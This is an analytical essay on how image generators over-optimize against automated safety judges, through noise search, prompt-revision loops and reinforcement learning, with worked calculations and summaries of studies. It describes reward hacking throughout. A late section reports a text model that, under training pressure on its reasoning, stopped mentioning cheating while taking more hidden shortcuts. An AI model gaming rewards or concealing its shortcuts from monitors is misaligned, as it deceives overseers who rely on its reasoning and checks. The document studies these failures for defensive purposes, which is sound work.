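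### Searching a diffusion model's noise

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested guided search through real image generators. Their judges rated quality and fidelity to the prompt, so the results concern over-optimization in general, with no direct measurement of safety. They compared three ways of choosing the noise:

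- Random search is best-of-N, with a fresh starting noise for each candidate.
- Local search starts with one noise, tries several others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best and repeats.
- Search over paths denoises several images part of the way, adds fresh noise to make variations of each, and denoises them a little further. The judge scores a preview of each variation, and the search continues from the best ones. When the images are finished, it keeps the one with the highest score.

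The first experiments used a generator of ImageNet images. The judges were classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and DINO, a model that learns general visual features. Random search with either judge raised the Inception Score, but the images became much less varied as the search budget grew. The judge scored each image separately, so it didn't penalize repeating one highly rated kind of picture. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". It differs from fooling a safety judge, because each image may be a good example of its class and the lack of variety appears only across the whole set. But if a safety judge gave its highest ratings to a kind of unsafe image that it mistook for safe, the same narrowing would fill the output with unsafe images.

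Local search and search over paths lost less variety because they stayed close to their random starting points. Following the judge's exact gradient back through the generator required access to the internals of both models and much more computation, but had no significant advantage.

Ma and colleagues then moved to FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image generator, and used four judges. One rated visual appeal, CLIPScore rated the match between image and prompt, and ImageReward predicted human preferences. The fourth, an ensemble, ranked the candidates by each of those three scores and chose the one with the best average rank. The held-out judge, used only for evaluation, was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which graded the chosen images from 0 to 100 on qualities such as accuracy and originality.

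The main comparison used 200 prompts and a budget equivalent to 96 finished images per prompt. With random search, the average results were:

| Judge used to choose | Visual appeal | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Held-out grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Visual appeal | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
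| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images for either visual appeal or match with the prompt slightly reduced the other. Each judge evidently rewarded some features that the other did not, and selection favoured images with those features. The losses were only about 2% to 3%, and the held-out grade rose in every case. Nothing here resembles Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the search leaving the generator unchanged, so the chosen images are still ones it would ordinarily make.

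Random search also did better than the two more guided methods. It got the highest held-out grade for all four judges, and for the three single judges it also got the highest score from the judge that selected the images. With ImageReward, for example, it reached 1.58, compared with 1.50 for local search and 1.49 for search over paths. Ma and colleagues explain that random search can look anywhere, while the other methods use their budget to refine mediocre starting points. A small change to the noise also probably alters many parts of the picture at once, so the search cannot correct one detail and keep the rest, as it could in the opening example. With about 100 images per prompt, the query counts from pixel attacks therefore don't reliably indicate what a search can do through a generator. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with thousands of images, or with a better way of moving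 through the noise.

The ensemble had the highest held-out grade, about one point above ImageReward. That gap is based on one image for each of 200 prompts, without error margins, and the grader is a model that may favor the same kinds of images as the judges. The ensemble's gains on the other three measures are weaker evidence because it used those scores to choose images.

The ensemble did worse than ImageReward in all six categories of another benchmark, which tests whether a picture has the right colours, shapes, textures and arrangement of objects. Selecting images for visual appeal alone had lowered most of these scores, and the ensemble gave visual appeal a third of the weight. Adding a judge helps only if the qualities it rewards suit the task.

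Averaging ranks would be a bad way to include a safety judge. Suppose that one of ten candidates ranks first for visual appeal, first for fidelity and last for safety, for an average rank of 4. It would beat a candidate that ranks fifth, fifth and third, which averages 4.33, so the ensemble could deliver the image that its safety judge ranked last.

Operators have good reason to use search even if safety is not their concern. With search guided by the ensemble, the smaller generator PixArt-Σ matched FLUX's CLIPScore and ImageReward and got a slightly higher held-out grade (85.62 compared with 84.29), using about a tenth of the computation FLUX needed for a single image. Search also raised the scores of a version of Stable Diffusion XL already trained on human preferences. A company could therefore add search to save money or improve its images. If the search also maximised the safety judge's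 score, it could put much stronger selection pressure on the judge.

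## Revising the prompt after the judge objects

If a prompt produces only unsafe images, any image approved after redrawing is an unsafe one that the judge missed. Rewriting the prompt may produce a safe image. A written objection also gives the system more information than a score. A numerical search needs many queries to find out which change helps, whereas an objection such as "the man is holding a gun" suggests a change after a single image.

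The closest published version of such a loop is *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, by Jeon, Oh and colleagues at Korea University. One vision-language model, the refiner, both judges the image and rewrites the prompt.

### How the refiner works

The loop takes a prompt and a maximum number of rewrites, T_max:

1. Generate an image from the user's prompt.
2. Give the refiner the original prompt and the latest image.
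3. If the refiner answers "keep", deliver that image.
4. Otherwise, generate an image from the refiner's new prompt and return to step 2.
5. After T_max rewrites, deliver the latest image.

Nothing checks the image delivered in step 5. With T_max = 3, the loop can make four images, but the refiner inspects at most three of them.

The refiner also has no record of its earlier rewrites. Each time, it starts from the user's original prompt and the latest image, so a fix from one round can disappear in the next. Jeon and colleagues accepted this limitation because it let them train the refiner on single rewrites instead of whole sequences.

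To build their training data, Jeon and colleagues took 3,390 prompts from I2P, a collection of real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and made an image from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. GPT-4.1 then examined each prompt and image and either answered "keep" or wrote a safer prompt, with instructions to preserve as much of the original creative intent as possible. In one example, a cat with a gun became a cat with a toy water gun. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL, a small vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to imitate these answers.

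They then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring rewrites more likely. The score of an image i for the original prompt p₀ was

R(p₀, i) = 1 − Q16(i) + β × CLIP(p₀, i).

Q16 is a safety classifier that gives higher scores to images that look inappropriate. The CLIP term measures how well the image matches the original prompt, and β sets how much that match counts. The reward for a rewrite was the difference in R between the new image and the old one. The reward for answering "keep" was a fixed bonus of 0.3.

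The bonus teaches the refiner to stop when another rewrite would probably improve the image little. If Q16 gives an image 0.8 and a rewrite would probably lower that to 0.2, the reward for rewriting is about 0.6, which is more than the bonus. If the image already scores 0.25, even a perfect rewrite gains only 0.25 from Q16, so keeping the image gives a higher reward unless the rewrite also improves the match with the prompt. Setting the bonus too high makes the refiner stop too soon. With a bonus of 0.5, the two classifiers used for evaluation flagged 29% of images after three rounds, compared with 13% for a bonus of 0.3.

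### Results on familiar and held-out judges

The main test used 300 I2P prompts, 50 in each of six categories, and repeated the refinement ten times. An image counted as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged it. After imitation training alone, 35% of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images were flagged with one round, 33% with two and 31% with three.

Reinforcement learning lowered these figures much further, but it had trained the refiner to satisfy Q16. Jeon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier (MHSC), which was not used in the training. POSI, included for comparison, is an earlier system that rewrites prompts without looking at any image.

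| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flagged by Q16 or NudeNet | Flagged by MHSC |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 49% | 25% |
| POSI | 24% | 13% |
| Refiner, 1 round | 18% | 14% |
| Refiner, 2 rounds | 15% | 13% |
| Refiner, 3 rounds | 13% | 11% |

Most of the gain also appears on MHSC, the held-out judge. Three rounds cut the flagged share by 73% according to the familiar classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, and by 56% according to MHSC. With Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, the share flagged by MHSC also fell by about half. The refiner's advantage over POSI is less certain. After one round, the refiner was well ahead according to Q16 and NudeNet but slightly behind according to MHSC. By the third round it led on MHSC, but by only two percentage points, in a single training run with no error margins.

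The benefit of extra rounds also depends on the prompts. On a set of templates written to expose weaknesses in image generators, nearly all the improvement came from the first rewrite. MHSC flagged 74% of the original images, 20% after one round, 19% after two and 20% after three.

One comparison looks more like over-optimization. Safe Latent Diffusion steers images away from unsafe concepts during denoising. When Jeon and colleagues added three rounds of refinement to its strongest setting, Q16's average score fell from 0.142 to 0.030, but the share that MHSC flagged fell only from 13% to 12%. For harassment, MHSC's share doubled from 6% to 12%. That category has only 50 prompts, and MHSC may have been raising false alarms that no rewrite would remove. The pattern did not recur with Stable Diffusion 2.0, where MHSC's figure fell from 5% to 2%.

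No people checked the images. MHSC, the classifier from Unsafe Diffusion, agreed with human labels on only 73.5% of images in the test by Leng and colleagues. The held-out result makes it unlikely that the refiner merely learned to fool Q16, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining images were unsafe.

The loop behind these results also rarely stopped because the refiner approved an image. After three rounds, the refiner had answered "keep" for only 14.8% of prompts, so about 85% of the delivered images were final attempts that it never inspected. It kept only 7.9% of the first images, although Q16 and NudeNet left about 51% unflagged. For at least 43% of prompts, then, it rewrote the prompt even though the image had passed both classifiers.

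A larger refiner, with 7 billion parameters, behaved more like a loop that generates until approval. After three rounds, it had accepted an image for 89.0% of prompts, and Q16 or NudeNet flagged 16% of all delivered images. Even if they flagged every image the refiner had not accepted, at least one in twenty of the accepted images were flagged too. The MHSC results are for the smaller refiner, so they don't show whether the larger one had learned to approve images that only Q16 would pass.

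### Real and cosmetic repairs

A repair is real if careful reviewers who would have rejected the old image would accept the new one. It is cosmetic if it changes the feature the judge named but reviewers would still reject the image. A cosmetic repair that the judge approves is a miss.

Suppose a policy forbids pictures of one person injuring another, and a user asks for a tavern brawl. The first image shows a man on the floor with a bleeding forehead and another man standing over him with a broken bottle. The judge objects to the visible blood.

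A real repair might show the two men arm-wrestling while the other drinkers cheer. The tavern and the rivalry remain, but nobody gets hurt. A cosmetic repair removes the blood and leaves the injured man under the bottle. This answers the objection as written but also removes the evidence the judge relied on, so the image may be more likely to pass than an ordinary unsafe one.

The wording of the objection therefore matters. If the judge objects that "one man is injuring the other", removing the blood would not answer the objection, but a judge that recognises violence mainly by blood is unlikely to write that. If the judge then checks only whether the blood is gone, it will approve a picture that still shows the injury, whereas applying the whole policy to the new picture gives it another chance to detect the injury.

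Redrawing the brawl as a cartoon could be either kind of repair, depending on the policy. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-editing system whose policy permits graphic violence in a clearly non-photorealistic setting but forbids nudity in any style, so turning a photograph into a cartoon can repair a violent image but not a nude one.

The training examples include changes of both content and style. GPT-4o criticised each image under the policy and rewrote the prompt, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the next version. In one sequence, a person's insulting sign became a positive message, which removed the harassment. In another, a nude figure became partly and then fully clothed. The finished system, by contrast, edited an image of pain and blood to express them through blue and red colours. Whether that is a real repair depends on what remains recognisable and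 on whether the policy forbids the subject or only a realistic depiction of it.

A calculation shows how much the balance matters. Suppose a prompt produces only unsafe images, and the judge approves 10% of ordinary unsafe images, 60% of cosmetic repairs and 95% of safe images. Each rewrite of the prompt has a 20% chance of leaving the harm as visible as before.

| Real repairs | Cosmetic repairs | Unsafe image approved, per rewrite | Unsafe share of approved images |
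|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 30% | 50% | 32% | 53% |

Redrawing the original prompt would get an unsafe image approved on 10% of attempts, and all the approved images would be unsafe. Rewriting the prompt produces some safe images, so a smaller share of the approved images are unsafe. But each rewrite is more likely than a redraw to get an unsafe image approved, because cosmetic repairs raise the judge's miss rate from 10% to 35% in the first row and 46% in the second.

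### Why preserving intent favours cosmetic repairs

When the user's intent is harmless, preserving it makes the system more useful. The user who wanted a cat with a gun may be quite happy with a water pistol. Preserving intent is harder when the forbidden element is what the user asked for, because removing it makes the image match the request less well.

The refiner's reward contains this conflict because CLIP compares the new image with the original prompt, including its harmful part. Suppose the arm-wrestling picture, a real repair, scores 0.05 on Q16 and 0.22 on CLIP, while the bloodless brawl, a cosmetic one, scores 0.10 and 0.30. Their rewards are then 0.95 + 0.22β and 0.90 + 0.30β. The cosmetic repair gets the higher reward whenever β exceeds 0.625, even though Q16 correctly rates it as slightly less safe. If Q16 relied on blood and rated both pictures equally, the cosmetic repair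 would get the higher reward for any positive β.

The refiner's images matched the original requests less closely after three rounds than after one, with scores of 0.212 and 0.233 from BLIP, another model that compares images with text. This could mean that the refiner removed harmful content or that repeated rewriting lost harmless details, so it is hard to say what the refiner learned. The larger refiner kept a closer match, 0.239 after three rounds, and had a slightly higher share of flagged images, as one would expect if matching the request conflicts with avoiding flags.

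The evaluation of *SafeEditor* goes further in rewarding preserved intent. GPT-4o rated each image as good, fair or poor according to whether it expressed the unsafe concept abstractly, matched the user's underlying intent and had emotional value. It was told to give "poor" to an image that simply avoids the unsafe content without reinterpreting it. Zhang and colleagues measured safety separately, and their editor raised the share of images that GPT-4o considered safe from 85.3% to 94.4%. Their "human preference" score came from a model trained on human choices, so people did not check these repairs either.

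The system that asks for "artistic illustration style" after an image fails its check has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues designed that step to keep the prompt's meaning, relying on an earlier rewrite to remove harmful content. If the earlier rewrite misses something, the final step changes only how the harm looks, and the procedure they describe doesn't check the new image. Their results combine both steps and rely partly on Q16 and NudeNet, so they don't show how often changing the style was enough.

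### Human checks of self-correction

Researchers have tested similar loops on ordinary mistakes, such as a missing object or the wrong colour. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a vision-language critic writes an instruction and an image editor carries it out. An object detector decided whether the edit had fixed the picture. One annotator, who did not know which critic had produced each edit, reviewed a sample of the repairs the detector had approved. They confirmed 72 of 100 repairs to images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 58 of 60 to images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

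Training a critic on the detector's verdicts seems to have increased the number of false successes. The detector counted 420 repairs by the trained critic and 226 by an untrained one. In a further sample of 40 repairs from each, the annotator confirmed 60% of the trained critic's and 80% of the untrained critic's, though this difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for these rates and for correct images that the edits spoiled, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that training had improved the final results by 3.4 percentage points, rather than the 9.0 points measured by the detector.

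Automatic judges held out from training did not reveal the full problem. Agarwal and colleagues compared the trained critic with ideal instructions compiled from the detector's failure reports. By the held-out judges' scores, the critic achieved 97% of the ideal instructions' gain, but human-adjusted estimates put the figure at about 65%, with 234 net corrections for the critic and 358 for the ideal instructions. The human samples are small, but the gap is wide enough to warrant caution about the MHSC results.

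Images often stayed faulty even when the fault was correctly diagnosed. Given the ideal instructions, the editor failed to fix 61% of the faulty Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, and in more than half of those an object it had to add was still missing. A safety loop can fail in the same way if the revised prompt specifies a toy water gun and the generator draws a realistic pistol. A judge that inspects the new image can catch this, but the refiner's final attempt would reach the user unchecked.

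Other studies suggest that a few rounds are enough. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026), human raters comparing results for 150 prompts preferred critic-guided revision to generating candidates only in parallel. The critic could also return to an earlier image or start over, which limits the damage from a bad revision. In *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* (2026), improvement levelled off after two rounds. Its 23 annotators ranked four models in roughly the same order as the automatic score, but on only 24 test cases. In *EditRefiner* (2026), most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds. When editing continued, errors accumulated and the subject sometimes drifted.

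In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an image-editing loop that covered safety. A vision-language model inspected each image and wrote instructions for up to five edits, and four automatic judges rated the results. Lower scores mean safer images for the first three judges in the table, and higher scores mean safer images for the last.

| Judge | Original images | Loop with Qwen-Image-Edit | Loop with Step1X-Edit |
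|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| OpenNSFW | 0.059 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| SD-Safety | 0.108 | 0.189 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.98 | 7.98 | 8.18 |

With Step1X-Edit, all four judges rated the edited images safer. With Qwen-Image-Edit, three did, but the score from the fourth, SD-Safety, became 75% worse. The loop may have made repairs that only SD-Safety recognised as cosmetic. SD-Safety may instead have reacted to damage from repeated editing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found coloured blocks in later images from the same editor. We can't tell which explanation is right from the automatic scores, and no people rated the edited images for safety.

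No study seems to have had people check whether a revision loop's repairs actually made images safer. ku-dmlab's *Iterative Prompt Refinement (IPR) for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* provides the refiner's code, training data, trained models and an evaluation script, so other researchers could run such a study. Reviewers would need to assess the images from before and after revision under the same written policy, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

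## Training the generator on the judge's verdicts

A revision loop doesn't change the generator, so an error by the judge on one request affects only that image. Training on the judge's verdicts makes the features that led to approval more likely in later images, including those for other prompts.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Suppose the generator makes 24 images for one prompt and the judge approves three. If each approved image scores 1 and each rejected image scores 0, the average score is 3/24, or 0.125. A common training method subtracts that average from each image's score, so the three approved images get +0.875 each and the 21 rejected ones get −0.125. Training then makes the generator slightly more likely to produce images like the approved ones and slightly less likely to produce images like the rejected ones. If one of the three approved images is actually unsafe,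 it gets the same +0.875 as each of the two safe images.

If the judge rejects all 24 images, every difference is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. When a prompt yields only unsafe images, the generator therefore can't learn from it until the judge approves one by mistake.

Training also applies far more selection than a single request does. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) scored 1,152 images in each of 150 rounds, about 173,000 per training run.

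### What the KL penalty restrains

To stop the generator from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty from the judge's score. Training then maximises

E[R(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R(x) is the score, or reward, for image x, π is the distribution of images from the generator in training, and π₀ is the distribution from the original generator. The KL divergence, which also measures the strength of best-of-N selection, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new generator's images. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as formerly rare images become common. The weight β sets how much each unit of change costs.

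The best possible generator under this objective makes each image with probability

π(x) = π₀(x) × e^(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Soft best-of-N uses the same weights, with λ = 1/β, to choose within a batch. Here they apply to everything the generator can make.

Take the earlier prompt with u = 90%, m = 10% and f = 5%, and suppose the misses are systematic. Then 81% of the images are unsafe ones that the judge always rejects, and 9% are unsafe ones that it always approves, perhaps because the harm is in a caption. The other 10% are safe, and the judge approves each of them 95% of the time. With a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the best generator for each β is:

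| β | Safe | Unsafe, always caught | Unsafe, always missed | Approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 81% | 9% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 62% | 19% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 3% | 52% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 99% |

Lowering β to 0.2 removes almost all the violations that the judge can detect and more than quadruples the safe share. Lowering it further raises approval by only four points, and the safe share falls to 29%. By then, approval can rise only if the generator replaces safe images, which the judge sometimes rejects, with misses, which it never rejects. This is over-optimization, with the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in best-of-N.

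The penalty limits how far training can move the generator in any direction. At β = 0.2, training can multiply an image's probability by at most e^5, or about 148, so an image the original generator made once in a million draws would still appear less than once in 6,000 draws. This protects well against random static and other images the generator almost never makes, but it does little about harmful captions that already appear in 9% of the output.

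The values of β in this example do not apply to real systems, which scale rewards and calculate the divergence differently. Ban and colleagues used weights of 0.0001 for one generator and 0.001 for another.

### Rewards that overlook broken pictures

Most experiments in training image generators reward quality, so they show what happens to an imperfect score but do not measure safety. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, with four rewards:

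- HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things the prompt requests
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to decide whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training with a single reward mostly improved scores of the same kind and often lowered others. HPS led to oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of a planned 3,000. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes with the object in the middle, where a detector can easily find it. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier gains, but the colours were still oversaturated. With all four rewards, the generator produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head.

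To find out why such pictures scored well, Hong and colleagues made 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one visibly flawed one, and scored them with existing reward models. In the table's accuracy figures, a tie counts as half right. ImageReward is another model of human preferences, and ArtifactReward is the remedy Hong and colleagues built.

| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
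|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance, and the other two training rewards usually gave both pictures the same score. Flaws seem neither to raise nor to lower these rewards. ArtifactReward's scores did not rise meaningfully during training under the original rewards, which is consistent with the generator continuing to make flawed pictures because no reward penalised them. The oversaturated colours are a clearer case of training reinforcing a reward's mistake, since HPS gives higher scores to pictures with strong colour.

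ArtifactReward scores a picture by the probability that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic flaws. Hong and colleagues started with a one-line question and about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure collected the images the model misjudged, used them to improve the question, and kept the versions that worked best. One of the resulting prompts includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the 202 test pairs overlapped with the images used for this tuning, the 80% result is too high.

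Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. GPT-4o graded the realism of images from the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro on a benchmark called WISE. The arrows show the effect of adding ArtifactReward.

| Training reward | Realism, small model | Realism, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.66 |
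| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.65 |

Every reward made the small model's pictures more realistic, even without ArtifactReward, so an imperfect reward can still help overall. With the larger model, HPS lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 while raising GPT-4o's grade for beauty from 0.55 to 0.65. Realism seems to have fallen because the larger model's pictures were more realistic to begin with. ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, but it lowered beauty somewhat when HPS was part of the reward.

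This suggests that a second judge can catch errors a safety judge misses, once somebody has noticed them and labelled examples. But the second judge also makes mistakes, and the generator can learn to exploit them because that judge is now part of the training reward. ArtifactReward still preferred the flawed picture in 39 of the 202 pairs.

### Using a check as a veto

Ban and colleagues tried to add checks without training the generator to maximize a new score. They trained two generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, using a preference model built from about 5 million human votes. When they trained FLUX.2 on preference alone, its reward kept rising while the quality of its pictures levelled off and then fell. An automated grader, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated even the best version of the trained FLUX.2 above the original only 51% of the time, and the figure for Ideogram 4 was 27%.

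They therefore added a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions written separately for each prompt. Across 10,000 prompts, about 182,000 questions checked for requested content and another 26,000 checked that the image contained nothing the user did not want. Both kinds seem to be necessary. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and a model rewarded for preference and requested content added a solid wooden horse, which is easier for a checker to recognise. The questions about unwanted content counted only when the prompt called for strict adherence, because applying them to every prompt flattened acceptable backgrounds.

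Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it turned requested illustrations into photographs. They wrote a detector for each exploit. The photographic style detector compares the new picture with one from the original generator, since a single picture rarely shows whether the style has drifted.

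A detector can enter the reward as a bonus for clean pictures or as a veto. In the veto version, the preference score z becomes

z − v × max(z, 0),

where v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. Scores are measured relative to the average, so an image with z = 1.5 drops to 0 if a detector flags it, while an image with z = −0.5 stays where it is. A clean picture earns nothing extra. With the veto, Gemini preferred the trained model to the original 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% when clean pictures earned a bonus.

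The veto did not improve on training without detectors, which gave 64.2%. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto gave 66.0%. Both the averaged model and the one trained without detectors also beat the original FLUX.2 on Arena, a website where people compare pictures without knowing which model made them. The original was rated 1133, the model trained without detectors 1190, and the averaged model 1202, with a margin of about 13 points on each trained model's rating. The averaged model's 69-point lead means it would win about 60% of comparisons against the original. Arena voters never saw the model trained with the veto alone, so the ratings don't measure what the veto contributed.

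An operator could use a safety judge as the veto. This would remove any reward for looking safer than necessary, but it would still reward unsafe images that fool the judge. For example, if two equally attractive unsafe images both have z = 1.5 and the judge catches only one, that image gets 0 and the other keeps 1.5.

A safety veto would also have to be stricter than the version Ban and colleagues used, which cancels only the preference score. Under that version, an unsafe image that faithfully shows what the user requested could still get a positive total reward and become more common. The veto should cancel the whole reward and put rejected images below the average.

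### A steering policy trained on safety scores

Han and Lee (2026) ran the most direct safety test in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*. They left the generator unchanged and trained a small network, called a policy, to steer it during denoising.

At each step, Han and Lee's system predicts the noise to remove with the user's prompt, with a prompt describing unsafe content, and with no prompt. Comparing the three shows where the user's prompt and the unsafe one push the image in the same direction. The system subtracts some of that shared push:

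new prediction = original prediction − 3a × d.

Here d is the shared push, and a is a number from 0 to 1 that the policy chooses. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy makes this choice every five steps of a 50-step run.

The training score combined NudeNet, the nudity detector, with OpenAI's moderation service:

s = 0.4 × NudeNet + 0.6 × moderation.

An image counted as flagged if s exceeded 0.5. NudeNet can contribute at most 0.4, so it can't flag an image on its own. The moderation score is also hard to interpret, because the appendix names the service as "text-moderation-latest", which suggests a text classifier, but the method needs it to score images.

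Running both detectors on every unfinished image would have been slow, so Han and Lee trained a small probe to predict s from the generator's internal, compressed version of the picture. Training rewarded the policy whenever the probe's score fell, and penalized it for strong interventions and for moving far from where an unsteered step would have led. This distance penalty is similar to the KL term, but it compares only one step at a time, so several small departures can add up. The final reward was higher for a beautiful picture that matched the prompt and lower for one with a high s.

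The test used one image for each of 647 unsafe prompts that were not in the training set. Han and Lee also graded the images with Q16, the safety classifier used to train the prompt refiner in *Iterative Prompt Refinement*. Q16 was not used in this training, so it served as a held-out judge.

| Generator | Flagged by the training detectors | Flagged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.20 |
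| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 0.44 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.22 |

For all three generators, the improvement was slightly larger according to Q16 than according to the training detectors. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the flagged share fell by 53% according to Q16 and by 49% according to the training detectors. Q16 should have shown a smaller improvement if the policy had mainly learned to fool the training detectors. The prompt refiner, by contrast, had shown a clearly smaller improvement on its held-out judge.

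How much of the benefit came from learning is less clear. SAFREE, a method that requires no training, also reached 0.21 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Q16 flagged 23% of its images compared with 20% for the trained policy. Elsewhere, Han and Lee report 0.19 instead of 0.21 for what appears to be the same test, a discrepancy nearly as large as the policy's lead on Q16. The policy did somewhat better on prompts altered to get past safety filters, scoring 0.17 to SAFREE's 0.20.

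The probe's miss rate is a more direct sign of whether training shifts images towards a judge's mistakes. Of the images that the detectors flagged as unsafe, the probe missed 4% of those from the unsteered generator and 6% of those from the trained policy.

That rise could have happened without the policy finding any new weakness in the probe. Suppose 100 of the original images were unsafe and the probe missed four. Steering roughly halved the number of unsafe images, which would leave about 51. If it had repaired only images that the probe detected, all four misses would remain, and the miss rate would be nearly 8%. One would expect an increase to 6% if steering removed the easy cases faster than the difficult ones. When Han and Lee searched for internal states that fooled the probe, its miss rate reached 13%, and a search aimed at the whole steering system raised it to 17%. Training the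 policy optimised against the probe much less strongly than those searches did.

Han and Lee measured the probe's 6% miss rate against the detectors' scores, so the true rate must be higher if the detectors miss anything. Suppose the detectors miss 10% of the images that careful reviewers would call unsafe, and the probe misses the same images. The probe's true miss rate would then be 10% + 90% × 6%, or 15.4%. Han and Lee acknowledge that the probe inherits the detectors' gaps. No human reviewed the images, so agreement with Q16 is the best available evidence that they became safer.

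The design also gave the policy few ways to exploit the judges. The policy set one number every few steps, and that number could only weaken the push towards unsafe content. Training all of a generator's weights would allow many more kinds of change, including the strange colours and broken objects that Hong and colleagues found. Han and Lee's reassuring result may therefore be due as much to the policy's limited actions as to the quality of the judges.

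### When training removes the evidence

A text model provides a clearer example of training that hides a problem from the monitor. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of training any production model.

During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the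 reasoning caused the decline.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. The same thing could happen with an image judge that recognises violence mainly by blood. Penalising the generator for images the judge flags would make blood rarer, but the injuries could stay.

The parallel is imperfect, because a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, but an image is unsafe only if it shows the harm. Training against an image judge can therefore hide harm from the judge that people can still see, such as an injury without blood. This makes human review more useful for images than reading the reasoning was in Google's run.

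### When approved misses become training data

A company that trains its next generator on images the judge approved can end up training on the judge's mistakes, even without setting up a reward. Rao and colleagues showed how wrong answers enter collections of approved answers in mathematics. The effect can grow if the company repeats the process.

Return to the prompt with u = 90%, m = 10% and f = 5%. Suppose that each new generator learns to reproduce exactly the mix of images that the judge approved from the last one. The unsafe share of its output depends on whether the misses are random or systematic:

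| Rounds of retraining | Unsafe share, random misses | Unsafe share, systematic misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% |
| 3 | 1% | 51% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 60% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 92% |

Random misses soon disappear because each round checks the images again independently. An unsafe image that passed once by chance has a 10% chance of passing again, compared with 95% for a safe image. Systematic misses pass every time, so they gradually replace the safe images, 5% of which the judge rejects at random each round. If the judge always gave the same answer to the same image, the unsafe share would stay at 49% after the first round.

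If the judge's misses are systematic, the company's own measurements would look excellent. After one round, the judge's approval rate on this prompt rises from 18.5% to 97%. Its miss rate also rises, from 10% to 100%, because the judge had already filtered out every unsafe image it could recognise.

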